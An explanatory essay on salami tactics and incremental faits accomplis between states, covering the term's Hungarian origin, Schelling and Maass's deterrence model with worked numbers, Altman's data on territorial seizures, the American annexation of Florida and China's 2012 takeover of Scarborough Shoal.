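# Salami tactics and incremental faits accomplis in competition between states

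## What salami tactics and faits accomplis are

Salami tactics are a way for one state to gain ground against a rival through small changes, each too minor to justify a forceful response. For example, a state might extend a patrol slightly, move a fence, or put up a few buildings on a disputed reef. Each step is a *fait accompli* (French for "accomplished fact"), a change to the status quo that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or try to reverse. Strategists use both terms mainly for the control of land and sea. The usual recent examples are China in the South China Sea and Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, but the practice is much older.

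### From Budapest to the Cold War

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungarian party politics. Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War, explained in a speech of February 1952 how his party had reached power. In the election of November 1945 it won 17 per cent of the vote, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, which had the support of most of the peasantry. In *How we took over Hungary*, Rakosi (1952) said the Communists then pressed the Smallholders to expel their own "reactionaries" a few at a time. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their deputies. Further expulsions and arrests followed, and by 1947 the Smallholders' Party was falling apart. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", Rákosi said. He said the Communists took over the economy in a similar way, asking first for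 state control of the banks and only later for the nationalisation of the largest ones, because a modest claim gave opponents little to rally against. TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* reported his account to English-speaking readers that April, describing a sausage going "thin slice after thin slice".

Rákosi's boast was somewhat exaggerated. Soviet troops occupied the country throughout, and he admitted that their presence ruled out armed revolt. His party also controlled the state security police from the first day, so it did not have to win that control gradually. The historian Norman Stone thought the phrase "salami tactics" might have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent. Rákosi also worked mostly by making demands, which the Smallholders carried out themselves under pressure. In its later, international sense, the term usually describes a state that acts without making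 demands first.

That later sense owes most to *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. In its second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", Schelling writes that a child must have invented salami tactics. A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not yet count as being "in" the water. If the parent allows that, he stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper, arguing that he goes back and forth and so it all averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

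Schelling argued that nearly all commitments, meaning promises to respond if someone crosses a line, are vague about minor violations. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which the defender won't respond, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. An intruder can start below that threshold and escalate gradually. If no sharp break separates a trivial trespass from a grave one, the defender never faces the single dramatic challenge it promised to answer.

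### Force, coercion and the accomplished fact

Schelling's chapter "The Diplomacy of Violence" distinguishes brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength, while coercion threatens harm that the other side can avoid by giving way. Later writers added the fait accompli as a third option.

Suppose a farmer wants a strip of his neighbour's meadow. He and his sons can beat the neighbour's family off the field and occupy it, which is brute force. He can threaten to burn the neighbour's barn unless the neighbour signs the strip over, which is coercion. Or he can move the fence two yards one night, without fighting anyone or demanding anything, which is a fait accompli. The neighbour then has to decide whether two yards of grass are worth a fight.

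In the third method, the farmer takes the land himself, as with brute force, but keeps it only if the neighbour chooses not to fight. Like a blackmailer, he is betting on what the neighbour will decide.

Only some faits accomplis are salami tactics. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) classifies them by whether they are gradual or decisive, and whether they are coercive. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956 in a single step and without a threat, whereas North Korea's recurring small attacks gradually weaken the credibility of the alliance between the United States and South Korea. *Gray Is the New Black* (Bothwell, 2021), a US naval intelligence officer's proposal for military planners, uses the terms differently. It treats "incremental" moves, which are too slow to notice, as a separate approach from faits accomplis, which are too quick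 to stop.

The political scientist Richard Maass joins the two, and his is the fullest definition available. Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, describes the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation, and he picks out four features:

- **Rivalry.** The two sides compete over a long period and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. This is why a minor act matters to them at all. Maass excludes isolated episodes such as China's recovery of Hong Kong.
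- **Faits accomplis.** The state acts first and does not wait for consent. The act may be a longer patrol route, a new fortification or an occupation.
- **Limited scope.** The state keeps each step below what it expects would bring major retaliation. It can misjudge this. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had done so in Cuba, where it kept adding to the load until the camel's back gave way.
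- **Possible repetition.** More steps may follow, whether from a plan or because the first success opens a chance for a second.

The fourth feature is the hardest to apply. Maass says that salami tactics are a policy rather than an outcome, so even a single step that the rival defeats can count. The label therefore depends on what the state meant to do next. Outsiders can rarely know that when the state takes the first slice, so they tend to apply the term after it has taken several.

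### How the burden moves to the defender

Before the act, the defender only has to wait. It has said, or everyone understands, what will happen if the rival crosses the line, and the rival must decide whether to cross. Schelling compared this to parking a car across a road, which leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide.

After a fait accompli, a defender who wants to restore the old situation must make the attacker give up what it has taken. Schelling called this "compellence" to distinguish it from deterrence, and he thought it was harder. The defender has to start an action and keep it up, despite the harm to itself, until the attacker yields. It also has to set a deadline, because without one the attacker can stay where it is. A demand to withdraw is less clear than a demand to stop, because the defender must specify how far the attacker should go back. The defender must also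 persuade the attacker that retreat will not bring a second demand.

The blame shifts to the defender along with the initiative, because if shots follow, the defender will seem to have started the fighting. Maass quotes an older study of crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". James Holmes and Toshi Yoshihara write in CSBA's *Five Shades of Chinese Gray-Zone Strategy* that the defending government can either act and take the blame for a war or settle for half-measures, and that politicians who would rather put off hard decisions drift towards half-measures.

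The tactic's success depends on how hard the change is to undo. If the neighbour can pull up the fence posts without meeting anyone, the farmer has gained nothing. The change is harder for a defender to reverse when doing so requires a direct confrontation, which is why an attacker hurries to station troops or build structures.

The remaining element is the comparison of stakes, which some invented numbers can illustrate. A defender values a chain of twenty islets at 100 and puts the harm from a clash over any of them at 30. It would fight for the whole chain, but not for one islet worth 5. It might still fight for the first islet if it believed that yielding there meant losing the other nineteen. If a stand now would succeed and a later one would fail, it should fight once it puts the chance of losing the rest above roughly one in four. The attacker therefore has reason to keep that estimate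 low. The defender can usually tell itself that it will make its stand at the second islet instead, and that this would work just as well.

Deniability helps to keep the estimate low. Schelling described an intruder who claims that his trespass was accidental or unauthorised. The excuse makes a strong reaction look excessive, and if the defender does react, the intruder can withdraw without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, he carries on, and the trespass becomes a precedent. States use "volunteers" and "private citizens" for the same purpose. A respectable justification also serves this purpose. Maass gives the example of Hitler, who defended the annexation of Austria by appealing to national self-determination. Such justifications give officials in the rival government who already favour restraint an argument to use.

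Each repetition makes the excuse of an accident harder to believe, and frequent or brazen steps convince the rival that the intruder does not intend to stop. Uncertainty can also work against the intruder, who has to be careful with every small step when any of them might set off a large response. Schelling suggested that a country unable to honour every commitment in detail might gain from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable".

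### What defenders try to do about it

A defender would much rather stop the first slice than recover it. One way to stop it is to draw a *red line*, a stated or understood limit whose crossing is meant to bring a response. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) treats international crises as contests between one side's attempts to gain by fait accompli and the other side's efforts to block them.

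A defender who draws a line also needs a way to discourage others from crossing it. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens retaliation afterwards, as when a landowner warns a neighbour that he will regret moving the fence. *Deterrence by denial* makes the move unlikely to succeed, as a stone wall and a dog would. Punishment is weak against small steps because the defender has to carry it out after the loss, over something minor, when it would probably prefer not to. Maass therefore favours denial, backed by penalties short of war that a government might really impose.

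The difficulty grows when the place at risk belongs to somebody else. *Extended deterrence* is a promise to defend an ally or partner rather than one's own territory. Schelling remarked that nobody doubts the United States would fight for California. It is harder to convince an adversary that it would fight for distant places, and he doubted that treaties alone could do so. Salami tactics tend to work on such places, where the protector's interest is real but not vital.

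One answer to these tactics is a *tripwire*, a small force placed so that an attacker would have to fight it and so risk a wider war. The standard example is the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War. It could not have held the city, but Soviet troops would have had to fight it to advance, so Moscow would have had to decide whether to start a war. In slides that NSI (2018) published, Altman wrote that tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and that a state that can credibly deter an outright attack does not necessarily deter a small grab. He also listed drawbacks. Sending the troops can itself be a provocation, even a fait accompli, and allied troops may not be enough in places where sending American ones is not worth the risk. Maass is less enthusiastic. He wants forward troops to strengthen the local defence and not merely signal that help will come later, because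 that signal still depends on someone's willingness to intervene after the fact. They disagree partly because of geography, since a tripwire works only if it is in the attacker's way, and a garrison in the capital does little to protect an empty reef three hundred miles away.

### The quarrel over the "gray zone"

Much of the writing on these methods treats them as part of the *gray zone*, which is hostile competition kept below the level that would normally bring a military response. The term covers creeping expansion, propaganda, sabotage, cyberattacks, economic pressure and armed proxies. It spread through Washington in the mid-2010s, and critics objected to it almost immediately.

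Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, opened the attack with Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*|

One article argued that the idea of a "gray zone" made no strategic sense. Michael Mazarr defended the idea a week later in RAND's *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015), and Elkus replied in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015). Elkus thought the concept was neither new nor useful. He argued that Hitler's Germany had combined propaganda, subversion and small seizures in the 1930s, and that Schelling had long since explained the logic. Mazarr tied the gray zone to "revisionist" states, which want to change the international order, but Elkus noted that Britain, France and the United States had used similar methods to defend that order. His main worry was that analysts who argue about what to call an opponent's behaviour may neglect the goals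 behind it.

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), Hal Brands accepted that enthusiasts had stretched the term "gray zone" too far. One prominent account had applied it to both the Islamic State, which advertised its atrocities, and China's careful pressure at sea. But he thought a tighter definition could save the concept, and he pointed to Mazarr's, which specifies moderate aims, gradual and coercive methods, and unconventional tools. Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, still ranked the gray zone among the most fashionable strategic concepts in the United States, while Fitton (2025), in *Gray Zone Geopolitics*, asked whether the American military should abandon it.

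For policy, Elkus has the stronger argument. Even on the tighter definition, a government that learns it faces a gray-zone campaign does not yet know whether it needs coast guard ships or better broadcasters. The fait accompli is a narrower concept and gives more guidance, because it refers to a particular act and the problem of undoing it. Policymakers can then focus on whether the defender can stop the act before it is complete or reverse it without much loss or risk. Van Jackson suggested that "gray zone" had become popular because policymakers lacked a well-developed concept of the fait accompli. But "fait accompli" can also be applied too broadly. An article in War on the Rocks criticises defence planners for now using it to describe the conquest of whole countries, such as an invasion of Taiwan. Maass's definition excludes such wars because it requires a fait accompli to be limited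 in scope.

Whichever definition is used, people still dispute who deserves the label, and states seldom apply it to themselves. American leaders pleaded self-defence when they took Florida from Spain in the 1810s, and Vladimir Putin justified the annexation of Crimea in 2014 as the protection of Russians there. China presents its coast guard patrols as ordinary policing of its own waters. Some of these justifications are pretexts, but Elkus warned against dismissing them all as propaganda, because Chinese and Russian leaders may sincerely regard their moves as answers to American pressure. Maass's definition doesn't settle whether a move is legal, since a state can change a situation without its rival's consent by lawful or unlawful means. Applying the definition does require some agreement about what the situation was beforehand, and where two states have claimed the same reef for decades,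 each can describe its own latest step as restoring it.

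## A formal model and the record of territorial seizures since 1918

A defender's choice between a small loss and a risky response is simple enough to write down as a game, and Maass does so in an appendix to *Salami Tactics*. The attacker moves first, and either leaves things as they are or carries out a fait accompli. The defender then accepts the result or retaliates. Many earlier models gave the defender only a choice between giving way and going to war. Maass lets retaliation take other forms, such as economic sanctions, and allows the two sides to expect different things of the future. He uses seven quantities:

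| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | influence that the attacker takes and the defender loses |
| c | cost to the attacker of carrying out the act |
| xS | further gains that the attacker expects afterwards |
| xR | further losses that the defender fears afterwards |
| r | cost to the defender of retaliating |
| v | probability that retaliation reverses the act |
| u | punishment that retaliation inflicts on the attacker |

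The letters S and R stand for "state" and "rival", Maass's names for the attacker and the defender.

The attacker has to predict what the defender will do, so it is easiest to begin with the defender. If it accepts the change, it loses i and expects to lose xR later. If it retaliates, it pays r for certain and still loses i + xR should the retaliation fail, which happens with probability 1 − v. Its expected loss is then r + (1 − v)(i + xR). Accepting is cheaper when

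r > v(i + xR).

In words, the defender gives way when retaliating would cost more than the influence it could expect to save.

An attacker who expects the defender to accept pays c and gains i + xS, so it moves when

i + xS > c.

An attacker who expects retaliation also suffers the punishment u, and keeps its gains only if the retaliation fails. It moves anyway when

(1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u.

Maass uses this last case to explain why Russia annexed Crimea even though it probably expected sanctions. An attacker unsure of the response weights the two cases by how likely it thinks each is.

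Maass's five conditions for salami tactics follow from these inequalities. A high cost of retaliation (r) makes the defender more willing to accept the change, which gives attackers a reason to threaten counter-retaliation and stress the danger of escalation. A low chance of reversal (v) has the same effect and also lets the attacker keep more if the defender fights. A low cost (c) makes smaller gains worth taking, so attackers look for places where sympathetic locals will do much of the work. Low fear of further losses (xR) also makes the defender more willing to accept, and attackers reduce this fear by announcing limited aims. High hopes of further gains (xS) can justify a first step that would not be worth taking on its own. Punishment (u) is not among the conditions because a defender who accepts the change does not inflict any.

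### Ten slices of two

Whether the defender fights depends heavily on its foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that retaliation costs the defender 4 and has a 0.3 chance of success. The defender will then fight only when i + xR is more than 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.3.

If the attacker tries to take a territory worth 20 all at once, the defender compares 0.3 × 20 = 6 with the 4 it would lose by fighting, and fights. If the attacker takes a slice worth 2 and the defender expects no further losses, it compares 0.6 with 4 and accepts. It would still accept if it expected later losses of up to about 11. A defender who judges each slice separately will lose all 20 through decisions that each looked sensible at the time.

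The attacker does much better by slicing. If taking the whole territory reduces its payoff by 4, whether in one operation or ten, then ten unopposed slices leave it with 20 − 4 = 16. A single grab that the defender resists leaves it with an expected 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 10, minus whatever punishment it suffers.

A defender that knows from the start that ten slices are coming resists the first, because all 20 is at stake. If it keeps failing, it also resists the next three slices, with 18, 16 and then 14 at stake. After four failures only 12 is left. Fighting would then save an expected 3.6 at a cost of 4, so the defender accepts the remaining six slices. The chance that all four attempts fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, so a defender with foresight stops the campaign roughly three times in four.

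A defender that resists from the first slice expects to lose about 16.6 in total, including losses from its own retaliation. If it lets the first slice go and resists from the second, it expects to lose about 17.9. The difference is small enough that a government with other troubles may still be tempted to wait, but after four such delays, resistance is no longer worthwhile.

The attacker therefore benefits from hiding its aims mainly at the beginning. When the defender loses the first slice, it has the most left to save and the least evidence that the attacker will take more. Each new slice makes the pattern clearer and leaves less to fight for. After the fourth slice, the result would be the same even if the defender knew the attacker's whole plan.

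All this assumes that a successful reversal ends the campaign. Maass's formula multiplies both i and xR by v, so retaliation that recovers the slice also prevents every later loss. If the attacker can return next year, fighting for one slice saves only 0.6, and even a defender with perfect foresight will give way each time. The formula may also undervalue resistance, because it leaves out the possibility that a costly punishment might discourage the next seizure even if it fails to recover the slice.

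Maass also combines the conditions for an unopposed grab into a single inequality:

r > v(c + xR − xS).

The inequality includes all five of his conditions, so it is a handy summary. It is necessary for an unopposed grab but not sufficient, because i has dropped out. Suppose again that the attacker is taking the first slice, with a cost of 1 to the attacker, and that both sides expect another 18 to follow. The right-hand side is then 0.3 × (1 + 18 − 18) = 0.3, far below 4, so the inequality holds. Yet the defender has 20 at stake and fights. Predicting the outcome therefore requires checking the defender's and attacker's conditions separately.

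Real governments cannot know these numbers for certain, and Maass treats all of them, including the defender's fears, as the attacker's estimates. An attacker that underestimates how much the defender values a place may therefore end up in a fight it thought it had avoided.

### How states have taken territory

Most of the statistical evidence on small seizures comes from Dan Altman. His *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) sorts territorial gains between 1918 and 2017 by method. It counts attempts to conquer entire states as brute force (Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990), cessions under threat as coercion (Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938), and attempts to conquer small parts of states as faits accomplis (Crimea in 2014). Maass, citing an earlier article by Altman, reports in *Salami Tactics* that since the First World War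 states have taken about nine pieces of territory by fait accompli for every one they have extracted by threats.

The coding affects what this striking ratio means. Altman defines a fait accompli by the attacker's hope that the adversary will relent, but his categories rely on the size of the target, presumably because size is much easier to observe. An army that seized a border district fully expecting a war would be in the same category as one that hoped to avoid it. The count may also miss some successful coercion, because quiet concessions by a frightened neighbour are harder to find in the records than military seizures.

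States might gain more land by seizing it than through coercion simply because they try seizure more often, so the ratio of gains doesn't show which method has the higher success rate. But an article in War on the Rocks reports that Altman found military faits accomplis more successful than attempts at coercion, so frequency is probably not the whole explanation.

Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without duplicates. Only one, the Argentine seizure of the Falklands, provoked a war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of any of them. One war in 36 is a rate of less than 3 per cent, but that rate would not apply to every island, because attackers mostly choose islands whose owners they expect not to fight.

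Small seizures have nevertheless produced very dangerous fighting. Altman noted in 2018 that nuclear powers had fought each other only twice. China and the Soviet Union fought in 1969 over Zhenbao, a river island the Soviets called Damansky, and Pakistan and India fought in 1999 at Kargil, in Kashmir. He cited both conflicts as reasons to take the fait accompli seriously.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a more comprehensive set of conquest attempts and found that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised, unlike attempts to conquer whole states. This finding challenges the common account that a *territorial integrity norm*, the shared rule that states may not take each other's land by force, made conquest fall sharply after 1945 and almost disappear after 1975. Before 1945, challengers often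 started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. They now more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war, and they increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

These choices fit Maass's model well. A place with no garrison is easy to take, and having to send forces and perhaps fire first to get it back makes retaliation harder and riskier for the defender. Altman still calls such seizures a calculated gamble.

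Altman argues against the norm by pointing out that seizures of small places with these low-risk features did not become rarer. If states had come to regard all taking of land as illegitimate, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. He concludes that the effective restraint is on aggression likely to cause war, and that the change in conquest is a symptom of war's decline, not its cause. A believer in the norm could reply that governments enforce it only against large violations, which would leave a similar pattern. Even then, the norm would do little to stop a state that takes small pieces.

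Altman's book *Taking Territory* (Cornell University Press, 2026) extends the record to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. The publisher's summary, in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), describes the fait accompli as the main form of conquest today. The book also traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong. This is consistent with the peaceful record of the island seizures, because most seizures can pass without a war even if a large share of the wars that do occur began with one.

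### Why take so little?

Many of these places are worth very little, and it is not obvious why a state would risk a war for them or seize them without first trying to bargain. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar, who published a formal model of the military fait accompli in 2016, offers an answer to the question about bargaining. According to War on the Rocks, he argues that the tactic results from a *commitment problem*, which arises when two sides could both benefit from a deal but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it.

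Suppose a state wants half of an empty valley that its neighbour controls. If it opens talks, the neighbour learns of its interest and can send troops to the valley during the talks. The neighbour may promise not to, but it would gain so much by breaking the promise that the state has little reason to rely on it. The state may therefore occupy the half it wants before opening talks.

Tarar also models uncertainty about the other side, which can make a fait accompli an alternative to war or to accepting an ultimatum. Maass objects that the model leaves out both retaliation short of war and the prospect of another grab. The second omission matters more for salami tactics. Once the state has taken its half of the valley, the neighbour is alert and can garrison the rest, so a state that fears losing surprise might take as much as it dares the first time. Tarar's argument explains why a state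 would seize land instead of asking for it, but gives less reason to expect a series of small seizures.

In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) address why states seize land of little value. They argue that neither the material worth of disputed land nor its ethnic make-up can explain most of the escalation in territorial disputes since 1945. In their view, people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers can win promotion or political office by taking a small piece of disputed land, especially in countries where the armed forces have more political power. In his 2026 book, Altman also emphasises image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions.

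If this is right, it complicates Maass's model, which treats the attacker as a single decision-maker. An officer may be promoted while the rest of the country bears the sanctions, so the punishment u has little influence on his decision, and a barren hill with an i close to zero can still be worth taking. The defender will also find it harder to judge what comes next, because the officer may be satisfied with his promotion, or his success may encourage other ambitious officers to try the same.

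### From single seizures to campaigns

Altman's data therefore support only part of the theory of salami tactics. They make it hard to dismiss small seizures as rare, and they show attackers choosing targets much as Maass would expect. But a list of conquest attempts does not establish that one seizure leads to another, because a country that took a single islet and stopped counts the same as one halfway through a long campaign.

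The defender's reaction to an isolated seizure is also a poor guide to how it would react to the fourth in a series. In the worked example, the same defender accepts a slice of 2 when it expects no more, but fights over that slice when it expects nine more. Repetition changes the defender's estimate of xR, and a count of isolated cases leaves out that effect.

Researchers could test the sequence more directly by following the same pairs of rivals over time to see whether a successful seizure makes another attempt more likely than a failed one does, and whether defenders resist more readily after the second or third. They would also have to include moves that take no territory from anyone, since a longer patrol route or a new building on land that a state already holds may be a slice in Maass's sense. Campaigns that never began because a defender had made the first step too difficult would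 be even harder to find.

Case studies can follow a sequence step by step. But Maass chose his two because they closely fitted his model's assumptions, and he left for later research the cases in which states did not use salami tactics. The cases he studied illustrate how his five conditions work together but do not show how often the tactic fails.

### Florida, 1810–1819

The older of the two cases is the American annexation of Florida, which Spain held with a few poorly defended forts. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to encourage people in West Florida to break with Spain. Rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. Mobile surrendered to American forces in April 1813 without a fight.

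Madison had meanwhile sent another agent, George Mathews, to East Florida. Mathews gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots", and in March 1812 they seized the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed him. He also told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back to Spain.

The largest step came under Madison's successor, James Monroe. In March 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men to fight the Seminoles, and by the end of the spring he had taken every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Monroe rebuked him strongly enough to persuade Luis de Onís, Spain's negotiator, that Jackson had acted on his own. The secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, then used the seizures to press Onís, warning him that if they did not settle soon, Spain "would not have the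 possession of Florida to give us". Spain ceded Florida in 1819. In return it got a fixed border running to the Pacific and an American promise to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain.

This case clearly meets most of Maass's conditions. The United States spent little, relying for years on a few agents, local rebels and frontier militias. Spain could not afford the reinforcements it needed to reverse the losses. It also risked losing far more than Florida if it retaliated, because rebels were already breaking up its empire in South America. Adams exploited this in December 1818 by threatening to recognise the new republics there. Two months earlier, at a conference in Aix-la-Chapelle, the European powers had agreed not to give Spain military aid.

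The Americans also tried to calm Spanish fears of further losses. In 1816 Madison offered to give up American claims west of the Sabine River, in Texas, in exchange for East Florida. A firm boundary later became Spain's main demand. But six years after the treaty, Adams instructed the American minister to newly independent Mexico to raise the possibility of moving the border beyond the Sabine.

Hidden aims mattered less in Florida than in the example of the ten slices. Three presidents had openly wanted the territory, and Spanish leaders described American conduct as "Machiavellian". Spain could foresee much of what it would lose. It gave way because it had almost no chance of reversing the seizures and could lose an empire by trying. In Maass's formula, even a very large xR has little effect when v is close to zero.

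The ending also makes it hard to separate the fait accompli from coercion. The United States took Baton Rouge and Mobile by acting first, but it gained the rest of Florida through a treaty that Spain signed under a threat Jackson's seizures had made believable. A researcher who coded the 1819 cession by itself would probably call it a success for coercion, although eight years of faits accomplis had left Spain with little to bargain over.

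## Scarborough Shoal from the 2012 standoff to 2026

China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 without either side firing a shot, and it has tightened its hold since. The Philippines has never given up its claim, and Taiwan also claims the shoal. The shoal is a ring of coral, mostly under water, about 240 kilometres west of the main Philippine island of Luzon and nearly 900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. The ring encloses a lagoon of about 130 square kilometres that offers good fishing and shelter from typhoons. Filipinos call the shoal Bajo de Masinloc or Panatag, and the Chinese call it Huangyan Dao.

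### The standoff

On 8 April 2012, a Philippine aircraft spotted Chinese fishing boats anchored at Scarborough Shoal. The Philippines then had de facto control of the shoal, and its navy had often detained or expelled Chinese fishermen. Manila sent its largest warship, the frigate *Gregorio del Pilar*, which arrived early on 10 April. Armed sailors boarded the boats and found giant clams, coral and live sharks, which had been caught in violation of Philippine law. When the sailors left to prepare the arrests, the fishermen called Hainan for help. Two unarmed ships from China Marine Surveillance, a civilian agency, were patrolling nearby and took up position outside the lagoon's narrow mouth. The fullest neutral chronology comes from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

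Sending the frigate was a poor choice. The Philippine journalist Tordesillas (2016) explains in *PNoy, Del Rosario responsible for PH losing control of Scarborough shoal* that, by custom, civilian ships deal with civilian ships and navies with navies. Ely Ratner of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in 2013 that the Philippines regularly used its navy for police work because it had so few other ships. But the warship let Beijing accuse Manila of militarising a fishing dispute, and several neighbouring governments agreed.

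Manila replaced the frigate with a coast guard ship on 12 April, and a third Chinese ship arrived the same day. On the 13th the two sides nearly settled the standoff. Chinese ships escorted the fishing boats out, leaving one government vessel on each side. But talks collapsed that evening because Manila objected to the fishermen keeping their catch and neither government would withdraw its last ship first. Ten days later Chinese state media announced that two vessels had left as a goodwill gesture. The Philippines dismissed the announcement, perhaps out of confusion, and sent a second fisheries vessel into the lagoon.

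Manila then turned to the United States, its ally under a 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty. When ministers met in Washington on 30 April, the Americans reaffirmed the alliance and promised to help build up Philippine maritime forces. They did not say whether the treaty covered a clash in the South China Sea. According to AMTI, they were also frustrated with Manila's handling of the crisis. China made it easy for them to stay out by keeping its navy over the horizon and using civilian ships at the shoal, so there was no armed attack that could trigger the treaty.

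The number of Chinese vessels at the shoal grew. AMTI counts five government cutters and more than a dozen trawlers on 21 May, against two Philippine vessels. Tordesillas gives much higher numbers for about ten days earlier, with ten surveillance ships, 30 fishing boats and 50 dinghies against three Philippine ships. Accounts differ on who strung ropes across the entrance to the lagoon. Ratner describes a barrier that Chinese government ships and fishermen reportedly put up together. Fu Ying, then China's vice foreign minister for Asia, blames angry fishermen alone. She says in *Huangyan Dao* (2023) that they wanted to stop armed Philippine coast guard vessels from relieving one another inside the lagoon.

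China also appears to have applied economic pressure. In early May its ports turned away Philippine fruit, and Chinese tourists cancelled their trips. Ratner treats both as coercion. AMTI is more cautious about the fruit, because Chinese officials had begun moving towards a quarantine in March, before the standoff, and had imposed similar bans on genuine health grounds as recently as 2011. Beijing may have found an existing inspection dispute useful.

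On 15 June the Philippines withdrew its last two ships, citing an approaching typhoon. Chinese ships stayed, and by July they were reportedly chasing Filipino fishermen away.

### The disputed withdrawal

Within days Manila was protesting that China had promised to leave too. The supposed promise dates from a meeting at a Virginia hotel on 1 June between Fu and Kurt Campbell, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia. Ratner gives the American version, in which US officials brokered what they thought was a deal for both sides to withdraw, and China let the deadline pass. *The back channels* (Tordesillas, 2012) gives the Philippine foreign ministry's version, in which the two sides agreed to "the simultaneous pullout of all vessels inside the shoal" and the removal of the barrier. The ministry said that the Philippines had done its part on 4 June.

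Fu denies making any such agreement. She writes that she told Campbell she had no authority to promise anything, but suggested that if the Philippine boats left the lagoon, the small Chinese patrol boats would have no reason to stay. By her account, both sides' boats were out of the lagoon by 5 June. She also says she told him that China would keep its guard over the shoal, which would rule out a complete withdrawal.

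A third account comes from Antonio Trillanes, a Philippine senator whom President Benigno Aquino was using as a back channel. Trillanes met Fu and another Chinese official some 16 times between May and July. He says he was arranging for the ships to leave in turn, because the lagoon's mouth was too narrow for them to leave together. On the morning of 4 June, Aquino telephoned to complain that China had broken an agreement to withdraw simultaneously, which Trillanes had never heard of. Aquino told him that the foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, had ordered a Philippine vessel out without the president's knowledge. Del Rosario was relying on the US ambassador, who had passed on word from Washington that Beijing had agreed.

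According to Trillanes's report, the Chinese then did much of what he asked. One surveillance ship left the lagoon that afternoon and another on 6 June. When the last Philippine ships left on 15 June, China recalled its remaining fishing boats and dinghies but kept eight surveillance ships in the area. It cut that number to three in early July.

All these witnesses had something to defend. Fu was answering a charge of bad faith, Trillanes was del Rosario's rival, and the Americans had to explain a failed mediation. It is also uncertain who said one of the best-known lines in the affair, "there was never a commitment for a total pullout." AMTI attributes it to Trillanes, which would make it an admission by a Filipino negotiator. Tordesillas's 2012 article attributes it to an unnamed Chinese source, which would make it a self-interested denial.

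The accounts overlap more than the accusations suggest. The Philippine ministry's wording, like Fu's, covered vessels *inside* the shoal. If that was the whole deal, China could have honoured it while keeping ships in the surrounding waters. The ministry insisted in July that Chinese ships and the barrier were still in place, which contradicts Fu. But none of the participants mentions a written text, and the proposal passed through at least three people before it reached Aquino. A misunderstanding over a spoken suggestion seems more likely than a clear agreement that China broke.

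The misunderstanding doesn't explain why China stayed after it was obvious that Manila expected it to leave. Through Trillanes, Beijing offered to withdraw the last three ships if the Philippines kept the dispute out of a regional meeting on 9 July. It also promised to build nothing at the shoal. Aquino's cabinet chose to raise the dispute anyway. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) quarrelled so badly over it that its foreign ministers, for the first time, failed to issue a joint statement, and the Chinese ships remained.

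China's gain does not fit neatly with the idea of a state that acts first. In *The 2012 Scarborough Shoal Standoff*, Wong (2024) concludes that the Philippines started the crisis and that China escalated it through "reactive assertiveness", answering a rival's move with a much larger one. The fait accompli came in June, when the Philippine ships had left and China's remained. Until then, each side could hope to outlast the other. Afterwards, the Philippines decided not to try to recover its position, which would have required sending ships back and making a larger fleet leave.

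### Control without construction

China has used ships to hold the shoal ever since. In May 2016 Tordesillas wrote that three Chinese vessels were still keeping Filipino fishermen out. Access then changed with relations between the two countries. President Rodrigo Duterte flew to Beijing in October 2016 to seek investment, and Filipino boats were soon fishing around the shoal again. The journalist Humphrey Hawksley describes a Chinese official visiting Masinloc, a fishing town on Luzon, to invite the local fishermen's association on an all-expenses-paid tour of China. By September 2023 relations had worsened, and the Philippine coast guard was denouncing a floating barrier that kept its fishermen out of the lagoon. Opening and closing access gave China something to trade, and each time Filipinos returned, it was with Chinese permission.

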